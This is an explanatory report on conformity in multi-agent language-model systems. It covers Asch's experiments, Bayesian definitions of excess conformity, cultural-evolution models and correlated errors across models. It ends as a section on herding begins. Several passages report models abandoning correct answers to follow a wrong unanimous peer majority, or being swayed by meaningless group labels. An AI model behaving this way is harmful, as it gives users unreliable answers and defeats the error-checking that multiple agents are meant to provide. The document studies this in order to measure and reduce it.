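# Conformity in Multi-Agent AI Systems: Defining It, Measuring It and Tracing the Errors It Causes

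## Background: agents that see each other's answers

In a multi-agent AI system, several running instances of AI models, called agents, work on a shared task and exchange messages. In most such systems the agents are large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, and each message is text that may give an answer, the reasons for it and sometimes a statement of confidence. Agents that see their peers' answers often move toward the answer most of those peers gave. Researchers call this conformity, a term from social psychology, where the classic experiments date from the 1950s.

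Developers often add agents to catch mistakes. That works only if an agent can keep a well-supported answer when several others give wrong ones, and change its answer when it is wrong.

### How a group of agents reaches a decision

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formally describes these systems in terms of the agents, what each can observe and do, what each is trying to achieve, and which agents may send messages to which others at each moment. Each agent also has a history of what it has observed, received and done, and a policy that turns this history into probabilities for its next action. The messaging rule matters most for conformity, since an agent that never receives its peers' answers cannot follow them.

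A typical run on a single question goes like this:

1. Each agent receives the question, perhaps along with documents or tools of its own, and gives a first answer.
2. The system shows each agent some or all of the other agents' answers.
3. Each agent answers again and either keeps its first answer or changes it. The exchange may go on for several rounds.
4. An aggregator turns the final answers into one decision.

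The aggregator can be a simple vote, an agent that reads the discussion and writes a summary, or a moderator that runs the discussion and makes the final decision. A vote only counts the agents' answers, so any distortion has to come from those answers. A summarising agent or a moderator is also a language model, so the majority can sway it directly. Huang and colleagues ran repeated discussions in which every agent's message went to all the others, and report that the majority's view remained influential even when the moderator's starting position explicitly opposed it.

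In multi-agent debate, several agents, often copies of the same model, first answer a question separately. Each agent then receives the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to examine them and give an updated answer. After a few rounds, a vote or a judging agent decides the final answer. Debate is meant to let an agent that has made a mistake find the correction in a peer's reasoning, which depends on the agents not all making the same mistake. But each agent also sees how many peers hold each view, so it might switch because an argument exposed its mistake or simply because it was outnumbered. The transcript can look much the same in both cases.

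### Private signals, priors and posteriors

To judge whether an agent changed its belief too much, we need to know how much the evidence should have changed it, which probability theory can describe. An agent's prior is the probability it gives a claim before it sees a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. A private signal is evidence an agent has apart from what other agents report, such as a document that only it has retrieved, the output of a test it ran, or a line of reasoning it worked through alone. Copies of one model that receive the same prompt may each have very little private signal, because they differ only through randomness in how the model generates text.

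One agent starts with a prior of 0.50 that a claim is true. It runs a check that gives the right verdict 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and the check returns "false". Out of 100 such claims, 50 true and 50 false, the check would return "false" for about 35 of the false claims and 15 of the true ones. The claim is true in 15 of those 50 cases, so the agent's posterior for "true" is 0.30.

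This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use with log-odds, because the agent can then add up independent pieces of evidence. If a claim has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. An agent that starts at a probability of 0.50 has log-odds of zero. A verdict of "false" from the 70% check adds log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85 with natural logarithms, which brings the probability to 0.30, as before. A second "false" from an independent 70% check would bring the total to −1.69, or a probability of about 0.16. If the second result were "true" instead, the two would cancel and the agent would be back at 0.50.

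The prior is also part of this sum. An agent with a prior of 0.90 would start with log-odds of 2.20, and after one verdict of "false" it would still give the claim a probability of 0.79. So two agents can look at the same evidence, both reason correctly, and still disagree because their priors differ.

The addition is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Repeating the same test result in more messages adds no evidence.

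Now three peers tell the agent that puts the probability of the claim at 0.30 that the claim is true. Each peer is right 60% of the time, so each is less reliable than the agent's own check. Whether the three reports together outweigh that check depends on how much evidence they add up to, and on whether the peers worked separately or took their answer from one another.

### Asch's line experiments

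The psychologist Solomon Asch studied a case in which the individual had very strong evidence of his own. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked groups of seven to nine male college students which of three lines matched a fourth in length. They answered aloud in seating order on each of 18 trials. Only one member of each group was a real subject. The others were confederates whom Asch had coached. On six trials the confederates answered correctly, which helped make them credible. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all chose the same wrong line, which differed from the correct length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else before he answered.

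Asch ran 123 subjects through this procedure, and they gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the critical trials. He also had 37 students judge the lines individually and in writing, and they erred 0.7% of the time. Without this comparison, difficulty in judging the lines could explain the subjects' errors.

Subjects differed widely, with 24% never erring on a critical trial and 27% erring on eight or more of the twelve. Most answers were still correct, which Asch took to mean that the lines themselves remained the strongest influence on what people said, a point textbooks have often left out.

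Many accounts instead give a figure of about 32%, from Asch's first report in 1951. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites that report for a fall in conforming answers from about 32% to 5.5% when one ally gave the correct answer. Asch (1955) wrote in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, an article for a general audience, that a truthful partner reduced conformity to one fourth. The two reductions differ somewhat in size, but both are large.

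Much of the ally's effect evidently came from breaking the majority's unanimity, rather than from supplying the right answer. Errors still dropped, to 9%, when Asch added a dissenter who was even further from the truth than the majority.

Subjects also erred more often as the number of opponents rose from one to three: 3.6% of the time against one, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities, of up to 15 people, had little additional effect.

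Later researchers have replicated the result many times. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found an error rate of 33% with five confederates. When they paid subjects for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%, so some of the conformity in the original design probably occurred because subjects lost no money by answering wrongly. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 strict replications, in which the average error rate was 25%. The effect is real, but there is no single human conformity rate to compare an AI system with.

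### Two kinds of social influence

Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded that the group was right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Many suspected that the others were following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence, and psychologists still use the distinction. Informational influence is an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", since other people may know better. Normative influence is an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", out of a wish to fit in or at least to avoid ridicule.

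To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard reran Asch's task with 101 students and varied the social setting while keeping the majority's answers the same. Each subject faced 24 critical trials across two series. Subjects who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction. The average was 5.92 when partitions separated the subjects and lights on a panel showed the others' supposed answers. It rose to 12.47 when the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the five most accurate groups. The lines were the same and the others' answers were no better as evidence, but subjects now belonged to a team, and seven of the 15 in this condition spontaneously mentioned feeling obliged to the other members.

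The groups were small, at 13 to 15 people per condition, and many subjects in the partitioned setting did not realise that their answers were anonymous. The 5.92 errors that remained there are therefore an unreliable measure of informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard still thought that informational influence was strong in Asch's task. They remarked that a subject with his eyes closed might stake his life on what everyone else in the room agreed on. This complicates the usual reading of Asch, because if people judge such lines correctly more than 99% of the time, agreement among several of them is strong evidence, and it is reasonable for a subject to briefly doubt his own eyes.

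In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) reviewed the later literature and meta-analysed 125 Asch-type studies. Bond argued that normative influence is likely to be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and informational influence when they answer privately and communicate with the majority indirectly.

The concept of informational influence applies to language models with little change. A peer's answer is text in the agent's input, and it can be good or bad evidence about the question regardless of who or what reads it. Normative influence is harder to apply because Deutsch and Gerard defined it by the feelings that come from meeting expectations (solidarity or self-esteem) or failing to meet them (alienation, anxiety or guilt). It is unknown whether anything comparable happens in a language model, and an experiment that records only the model's answers cannot resolve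 the question.

Such experiments can show that answers shift with social details that have no bearing on the truth. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) questions with one correct answer, alongside seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own earlier answer to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. When the prompt assigned both the model and the peers to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4%. When the peers were from "Group Green" instead, it was 4.2%, although the colours meant nothing. This looks a lot like wanting to fit in, but a model might also do it because it learned from human writing, in which people side with their own group. Calling a model's conformity "normative" is an analogy that describes a pattern in its answers, not the cause.

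The analogy also does not always hold. In the same experiments, when the model and the majority belonged to the same group, a correct ally from that group made almost no difference. Averaged over several kinds of group label, the rate was 16.4% with the ally and 16.7% without. Planting one dissenting agent among the others, a safeguard based on Asch's finding, may therefore have little effect.

### When an agent changes its answer

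Following the group can correct a model's errors as well as cause them. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted Asch's design to language models, using 3,299 multiple-choice questions. A model answered each question alone, then after six peers had all given the correct answer, and again after six peers had all given a wrong one. The results for Qwen2-7B, a small model of an earlier generation, show why both peer conditions are necessary. With correct peers, it got right 98.7% of the questions it had missed alone, which by itself would look like excellent learning from others. But it also got wrong 95.3% of the questions it had answered correctly alone when its peers were wrong. The model seems to have followed its peers almost regardless of what they said.

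A single changed answer reveals much less than that. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which had put the probability of "true" at 0.30, reads its three peers' reports and now answers "true". If the claim is true, the switch helped, but the agent may still have given its peers far more weight than they deserved. The agent may also have weighed the reports well and been unlucky if the claim is false, since even fully rational agents sometimes follow one another into a mistake. The log records only that the agent said "false", saw three answers of "true", and then said "true", so we can't tell from it whether the agent learned something from its peers or conformed.

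## Defining conformity by comparing beliefs with and without the majority

To decide whether a switch like that was conformity, we need to know what the agent would have answered if it had not seen its peers' answers. Huang and colleagues build their definition on this comparison, in the part of their paper about what they call majority sway bias. They use five symbols:

- θ (theta) is the true state of the matter in question, for example whether a claim is true or false.
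- s is an agent's private signal about θ.
- b is the belief that an agent reports, which consists of a probability for each possible state.
- m is the belief that the majority reports in the current round.
- d is the system's decision. It matters only for conformist error, in which the size or pressure of a wrong majority makes the system more likely to adopt its answer.

Each agent has its own s and b, and everything except θ can change from round to round. If we leave out the subscripts for agent and round and write b′ for the agent's belief in the next round, the agents conform when

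Pr[b′ = m | s] > Pr[b′ = m | s, majority influence absent]

The vertical bar means "given". On the left is the probability that an agent with private signal s ends up where the majority is. On the right is the same probability in a counterfactual run, where the agent updates on its private signal alone. Huang and colleagues also put the definition in words: conforming agents give the majority extra weight "beyond what is justified by their private evidence". (In the paper's general framework, s stands for the state of the world and m for a message, so the letters change meaning from one section to the next.)

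Comparing the agent with itself is the right idea, but the formula needs four repairs before anyone can use it in an experiment.

### What it means for a belief to equal the majority's

The event in both brackets is that b′ equals m, but b′ is a set of probabilities. An agent that has moved from 0.30 to 0.75 for "true" is not certain of "true", and it would give exactly the same probability as its peers only by coincidence. If the definition is taken literally, both sides of the inequality could be close to zero even when the majority strongly sways an agent.

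One way to compare an agent's beliefs with and without the majority is to reduce each belief to a verdict, the answer the agent considers most probable, and compare how often the verdict matches the majority's answer. This suits experiments in which agents choose between fixed answers, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. The other way is to compare the probabilities the agent gives to the majority's answer. Verdicts are easier to collect, but they don't show the size of the change. With two possible answers, an agent that goes from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its verdict although its log-odds rise by only 0.08, while an agent that goes from 0.10 to 0.45 keeps its verdict although its log-odds rise by 2.0.

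The majority's report, m, should cover only the agent's peers, because an agent that already belongs to the majority and keeps its answer has not adopted anything. If the peers answer "true" or "false", m is the more common answer. If they give probabilities, there may be no obvious majority position. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, point out that many models of conformity use the average opinion, which can be far from what anyone thinks. If five people estimate a quantity at 0 and five at 100, the average is 50. They instead define conformity as a preference for opinions that lie close to many others. They tested this model on data from an earlier experiment, in which people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other estimates and could then revise their own. In many conditions, it fitted people's revisions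 better than models based on averaging.

Language models may combine opinions differently from people, but for both, measured conformity depends on how the majority opinion is defined. If three peers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63 and the most common answer is 0.9. An agent that ends at 0.63 has matched the majority opinion if that means the average, but is well below it if that means the most common answer.

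In a long discussion, the majority can also depend on whether we count messages or agents. In *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019) distinguish the behaviour that most individuals perform from the behaviour that occurs most often, and show with a mathematical model that the two can differ. Suppose one agent posts "true" four times and three agents each post "false" once. The majority is "true" if we count messages and "false" if we count agents.

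### Showing and hiding the majority

In the formula, "majority influence absent" appears next to s, as if it were one more fact about the run. A researcher might therefore compare runs that happened to have a clear majority with runs that did not, even though the two groups probably differ in other ways. Agents tend to agree on easy questions, and on an easy question an agent would often reach the majority's answer by itself. It would therefore match the majority more often in runs with a clear majority, even if it never read the other agents' messages.

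The comparison therefore has to come from an intervention. The experimenter takes one agent, one question and one private signal, and decides whether the agent sees its peers' answers. In the notation that researchers use for interventions, with v for the agent's verdict, the inequality becomes

Pr[v = m | s, do(show majority)] > Pr[v = m | s, do(hide majority)]

The peers have answered in both runs, so m is the same in each. In the hidden run, the agent is not shown m.

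The conditions with and without the majority should differ only in whether the agent sees the majority's answers, so both must include the request to answer again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer multiple-choice questions separately. On questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The copies changed 36.98% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, and 46.85% when they saw their peers' answers. Seeing the peers' answers therefore raised the rate by only about 10 percentage points, but a researcher who used the first answer as the baseline would attribute the whole 46.85% to the peers.

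The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On another set of questions, Hao and colleagues gave the model a fixed earlier answer to each question. The model changed 8.8% of these answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. So if the prompt with the majority tells an agent to reconsider, the prompt without the majority should too.

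Hiding all of the peers' messages in one run removes both their arguments and the information about how many peers support each answer. To measure the effect of that number alone, the experimenter would have to show the same arguments in both runs and hide only the number in one of them.

### Useful learning also counts as influence

Huang and colleagues' wording refers to what is "justified", but their formula compares the agent's belief only with the belief it would reach from its private signal. Peers' reports can also be evidence, so an agent that gives them any weight, even if they deserve it, can satisfy the inequality and so count as conforming.

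Suppose an agent has run a check that is right 70% of the time. Ten peers have each run a separate check that is right 90% of the time, and all ten disagree with the agent. The agent should switch, but the inequality would then hold for it, just as it would for an agent that gives in to ten peers who were guessing. An agent that ignores its peers would count as free of conformity, and a developer who selected agents on this basis would lose much of the benefit of using several of them.

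The paper's general framework has a similar gap. An agent updates its beliefs from its own observations, and the update equation has no separate term for how likely a peer is to send a given message if the claim is true and how likely if it is false. Without those two probabilities, we can't work out how much the message should change the agent's belief.

Huang and colleagues come closer to the right benchmark in defining a different problem, excessive deference to an agent labeled an "authority". They start from the probabilities that all the agents' evidence supports. Deference is excessive if the label changes which action comes out best and the system then follows the authority to a worse action. This benchmark includes the authority's evidence but gives no weight to the label. Conformity to a majority should likewise be defined as any change in belief beyond what the peers' reports justify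 as evidence.

### One agent, one round or an average

Huang and colleagues define conformity as a property of a "policy profile", meaning the policies of all the agents together, but their original inequality has subscripts for the agent and the round. They do not specify whether the inequality must hold for every agent in every round, for some agents and rounds, or on average.

It is also unclear what the probabilities are taken over. If the question, the private signal and the peers' reports are fixed, only the model's text generation is random. The experimenter can then estimate each probability by running the same prompt many times. If the probabilities also cover different questions, they depend on which questions the experimenter chose and how often the majority was right on them.

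The average effect of seeing the majority can be zero even when the majority strongly affects individual agents. For example, seeing the majority might make one agent 30 percentage points more likely to give the majority's answer and another agent 30 points less likely. Effects can also cancel out within a single agent if it follows the majority on hard questions and moves away from it on easy ones.

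Repeated rounds complicate the comparison further. In the first exchange, no agent's answer depends on what another agent said. In later rounds, an agent's own messages may have shaped the majority it now sees, and its supposedly private belief already includes what it read earlier. If the experimenter hides the majority only in round three, the comparison measures the effect of what the agent would have read in that round. To measure the effect of the whole discussion, the experimenter has to hide the peers' answers from the beginning.

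The simplest unit is therefore one agent answering one question in one round. Any claim about how an agent or a model generally behaves is an average over such cases, and researchers should describe the cases along with the average. One excessive move toward the majority does not establish a majority-following bias, because a bias is a systematic tendency.

### The repaired definition: three posteriors

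For one agent, one question and one round, let m be the answer that most of the peers gave. The repaired definition compares three probabilities for m:

- The private posterior is the probability that the agent gives to m when it answers again without seeing the peers' reports.
- The actual posterior is the probability that it gives to m when it does see them.
- The justified posterior is the probability that the private signal and the peers' reports together warrant, given how reliable and how independent the peers are.

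The experimenter gets the private and actual posteriors from the two runs, and has to calculate the justified posterior from what is known about the evidence. With L(p) for the log-odds of p, the two quantities we want are:

Majority influence = L(actual) − L(private)

Excess conformity = L(actual) − L(justified)

Majority influence is the whole effect of seeing the majority, and excess conformity is the part that the evidence does not justify. The rest, L(justified) − L(private), is the change the agent should have made.

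Plain differences in probability would be misleading here. A move from 0.95 to 0.98 looks smaller than a move from 0.50 to 0.60, but it takes more than twice as much evidence. Log-odds are infinite for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so the experimenter has to cap these probabilities or compare verdicts instead. If the agents give no probabilities, the share of repeated runs in which an agent chooses m can serve as a substitute, but only a rough one, because an agent can consistently give an answer in which it has little confidence.

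In the running example, suppose the agent moved from 0.30 to 0.75 when it saw its three peers' reports of "true", and stayed at 0.30 when it answered again without them. This satisfies the original inequality for both verdicts, since "false" became "true", and probabilities, since 0.75 is higher than 0.30. Majority influence is 1.10 − (−0.85), or 1.95.

That alone does not show a bias. Whether the agent moved too far depends on how good its peers are:

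| Reliability of the three independent peers | Justified posterior | Warranted change in log-odds | Excess conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Each right just under 66% of the time | 0.75 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Each right 80% of the time | 0.96 | 4.16 | −2.21 |

In the running example, the peers are right 60% of the time, and the agent gives the majority too much weight. The same shift in belief would be correct if the peers were right just under 66% of the time, and much too small if they were right 80% of the time. If the 60% peers had copied their answer from one another, their reports would be weaker evidence, and the agent's shift would be even more excessive.

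Neither quantity depends on whether the claim is true, so an agent can show excess conformity even toward a majority that is right.

An agent might also misread its own evidence, which can look like excess conformity. Suppose the check warrants a probability of 0.30, but the agent reports 0.45 when it answers alone. It then sees three independent peers, each 60% accurate, correctly adds 1.22 to its log-odds and ends at 0.73. The justified posterior is 0.59, so the agent's answer is too high by 0.65 in log-odds. The same error appears in the run without the majority, where 0.45 is also 0.65 above 0.30 in log-odds. When the experimenter can work out what the private signal alone warrants, it is worth subtracting this earlier error before attributing the excess to the majority.

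### How other definitions classify the same agent

Researchers have used several other definitions of conformity. The agent that moved from 0.30 to 0.75 comes out differently depending on which one we choose:

| Definition | What it compares | Did the agent conform? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement after exposure | The agent's final answer and the majority's answer | Yes |
| Adoption of a wrong majority's answer | The agent's final answer, the majority's answer and the truth | Only if the claim is false |
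| Strict conformity | The agent's answers before and after reconsidering alone, and after seeing its peers | Yes, since it keeps "false" when it reconsiders alone |
| Conformist transmission | The chance of copying the majority and the majority's share | No, because the majority is unanimous |
| Excess conformity | The actual and justified posteriors | Yes with 60% peers, no with better ones |

Measuring only agreement after exposure takes one run, and Hao and colleagues note that some studies of peer influence on language models do this. But without a baseline, an agent that would have said "true" anyway also counts as conforming. Research on animals has a similar problem. According to *Conformity in mate choice*, biologists often define conformity simply as copying the majority. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*,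 object that random copying can produce the same result. If three of five peers say "true" and an agent repeats the answer of one peer chosen at random, it will say "true" 60% of the time even with no preference for the majority.

Counting only wrong answers that match the majority avoids much of this difficulty when people or agents rarely make the same mistake alone, as in Asch's line experiments. But when an agent with a 70% check switches to the majority's answer, this definition counts the switch as conformity only if the answer turns out to be wrong, which the agent could not know. The definition also misses agents that give too much weight to majorities that happen to be right.

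Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also define conformity bias by the errors it causes. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, their guidance for organisations that use AI agents, they write that it leads agents to "reinforce each other's errors rather than providing independent evaluation". This describes well what an organisation should worry about, but it is about a group's behaviour and gives no way to tell whether one agent changed its belief too much.

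Hao and colleagues use a more careful definition, which they call strict conformity. An agent conforms only if it keeps its first answer when it reconsiders alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees what its peers said. In their experiment, agents kept their first answer when reconsidering alone in 3,277 cases, and switched to a peer's answer in 960 of those cases (29.3%) when they saw what their peers said.

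This definition is close to majority influence measured with verdicts, but it covers more than following the majority, because the new answer can match any peer, even one that all the others contradict. It also leaves out cases in which the agent changed its answer when alone, and the agent may have been least certain and most open to influence in those cases.

Strict conformity does not separate justified changes from excessive ones either. Of the 960 switches, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one (which Hao and colleagues call beneficial adoption), 295 went from the right answer to a wrong one (harmful adoption), and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. These categories depend only on whether the answers were correct, so they don't show whether a switch was justified.

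### Conformist transmission

Researchers who study cultural evolution call transmission conformist when people are more likely to copy the majority than they would be if they copied someone at random. This definition goes back to work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, compare conformist transmission with unbiased copying, in which each member of the next generation copies one person at random. If 60% of a population behaves in a certain way, unbiased copying will lead about 60% of the next generation to behave that way too. Under conformist transmission, the 60% might grow to 65%.

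In the standard model, each newcomer observes three randomly chosen people and adopts one of two behaviours, A or B. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) gives the probabilities. If all three people do A, so does the newcomer. If two do A, the newcomer adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3, where D is the strength of conformity. When D is 0, the newcomer copies without bias, and as D approaches 1, the newcomer almost always adopts the majority's behaviour. When D is negative, the newcomer adopts the rarer behaviour more often than it would by copying without bias.

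If p is the share of the population that does A, the share in the next generation is the sum over the possible samples:

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1−p)(2+D)/3 + 3p(1−p)²(1−D)/3

This simplifies to:

p′ = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1)

The last term adds the effect of conformity to unbiased copying. When D is positive, this term raises p if A is the majority behaviour and lowers it if A is the minority behaviour. With p = 0.60 and D = 1, the new share is 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.648.

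Cultural evolution research compares how often a person copies the majority with the majority's share, rather than with what the person would have done alone. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out that someone who copies a 60% majority with a probability of 60% would probably count as conforming in social psychology, but not in cultural evolution. In the running example, all three peers agree, so the majority's share is 100% and no agent can copy it more often. This definition therefore can't detect conformity to a unanimous majority, as in the main Asch experiment and many tests of language models. If one of the three peers had disagreed, an agent that said "true" in more than two thirds of repeated runs would count as conformist.

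Conformist transmission can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent initially gives a claim a 0.50 probability of being true and has no evidence of its own. Ten independent peers are each right 60% of the time, and seven say "true" while three say "false". The justified posterior for "true" is about 0.84, so an agent that always gives the more probable answer will say "true" every time, even though only 70% of its peers did. If its belief is 0.84, it shows no excess conformity.

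Henrich and Boyd make a related argument about evolution. If most people do somewhat better than chance, the most common behaviour is a clue to which behaviour works. They discuss the objection that when the environment suddenly changes, the common behaviour is outdated, so conformity could keep a population from adapting. In their simulations, natural selection still favoured conformist transmission under a wide range of conditions, including changing environments. That result depends on people also learning from their surroundings and on selection favouring those whose behaviour works, and a group of AI agents may have neither.

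The two-option formula can mislead when there are more than two answers, as in most multiple-choice tests. Suppose 40% of agents choose answer A, 30% choose B and 30% choose C. Denton and colleagues' version for several options raises A's share to 42.4% when D = 1, because A is the most popular answer. But if a researcher combines B and C into "not A", A appears to be a minority answer, and the two-option formula lowers its share to 35.2%. Researchers should therefore keep the different answers separate when they test whether agents favour the most common one.

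Inferring conformist transmission from a group's overall behaviour is also risky. When individuals conform in this sense, plotting their chance of adopting an option against its share of the group produces an S-shaped curve. Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 individuals choosing between two options and found that an S-shaped curve also fit the results better than a straight line when individuals copied at random from a small, fixed set of others, or when they all preferred the same option. Denton and colleagues report that another group later reran the simulations with different, possibly more realistic assumptions. The S-shape disappeared when individuals shared a preference, and was at most slight when they copied from a fixed set of others.

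Researchers disagree about how often such false signals occur, but copies of one language model could easily share a preference for a particular answer. Acerbi and colleagues recommend checking for such preferences by testing individuals who have had no one to copy. For AI agents, this means hiding the peers' answers, since a preference the agents already share will still show up when they answer alone.

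## Working out how much weight a majority deserves, and telling conformity from herding

In the running example, an agent's own check gives a claim a 0.30 probability of being true, and three peers, each right 60% of the time, all report that it is true. Adding this evidence in log-odds gives the justified posterior.

### Calculating the justified posterior

Each peer's report adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the log-odds of "true". If the three peers worked separately, their reports add 1.216 in total:

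−0.847 + 1.216 = 0.369

This is a probability of 0.59. Now suppose that only one peer examined the claim and the other two repeated its answer. The agent still reads three reports, but they contain the evidence of one:

−0.847 + 0.405 = −0.442

The justified posterior is now 0.39. When the peers were independent, the agent reached the right verdict by moving to 0.75, but was too confident in it. With peers that copied, the evidence still favoured "false", so the same move led to the wrong verdict, and the agent's excess conformity was 1.54 instead of 0.73.

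The agent may read the same three messages in both cases. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that sees only the reports can generally tell copied evidence from independent evidence. He also ran an experiment in which a language model wrote reports on made-up documents. When he increased the number of reports on a single document from 1 to 32 and combined them as if they were independent, the estimated range became far too narrow. It contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% with 32. Grouping similar reports did not solve the problem, because the groupings depended heavily on wording and hardly at all on whether the reports shared a source.

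An experimenter who wants a justified posterior therefore has to know how the peers' answers were produced. The easiest way is to set the peers' reliability and dependence in advance and state both in the prompt. If the peers are real models, the experimenter has to estimate both using questions with known answers.

Most real peers are neither fully independent nor exact copies. If k peers are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is ρ (rho), a common approximation treats them as

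k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent peers. With ρ = 0 this gives k, and with ρ = 1 it gives 1. The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, but somewhat too generous for yes-or-no reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the exact value for three agreeing reports that are each right 65% of the time and come from one source. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

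In the running example, the peers need to be worth about 2.1 independent reports to cancel the agent's own check. Three peers are worth less than that once the correlation between their errors exceeds roughly 0.2. A fairly small correlation can therefore determine whether the agent should change its verdict.

### How correlated language models' errors are

Developers sometimes use models from different companies, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 349 models answering 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random,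 the rates would have been 33% and 13%.

Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. But this doesn't fully explain the models' agreement. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

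Later researchers have used such correlations to estimate how many independent votes a group of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, for example whether one contradicts the other. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty between questions explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the questions more finely. Across three such datasets, he estimated that the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes and human annotators 4.0 to 5.8.

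Kohli's figures for unanimous votes matter most for conformity experiments, which often show an agent a unanimous majority. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent models of this quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. An agent can therefore reasonably trust a unanimous group of models, but much less than if the models were independent.

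The problem persists in stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better. Five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. The 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from 0.42 to 0.68, because the models made few errors on the 400 pairs. The errors of a strong model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07.

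If we keep the three peers in the running example at 60% reliability and apply these correlations, we get:

| Error correlation | Independent peers the three are worth | Justified posterior | Excess conformity of a move to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 0.21 (small open-weight judges) | 2.1 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| 0.39 (nine models, seven families) | 1.7 | 0.46 | 1.26 |
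| 0.56 (three frontier models) | 1.4 | 0.43 | 1.37 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 0.39 | 1.54 |

The correlations come from other tasks and from more accurate models, so the table only shows how much a realistic correlation can matter. With any of these correlations, the agent no longer has good reason to switch to "true". The models never saw one another's answers, whereas agents in a discussion can copy one another, which makes their reports even less independent.

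Adding more models helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under a mathematical model of correlated errors, the error rate of a majority vote stays above a fixed floor however many models vote. A vote can also be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

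The effective number of votes measures independence and is a poor guide to accuracy by itself. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the three frontier models were worth only 1.4 votes, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed group of 11 models was worth 3.8 votes and was right 91.5% of the time. The justified posterior must account for both independence and accuracy, because a majority with accurate members can deserve a lot of weight even if they are far from independent.

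### How rational agents end up ignoring their own evidence

Agents can also become dependent on one another without any of them making a mistake. Two 1992 papers showed how: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

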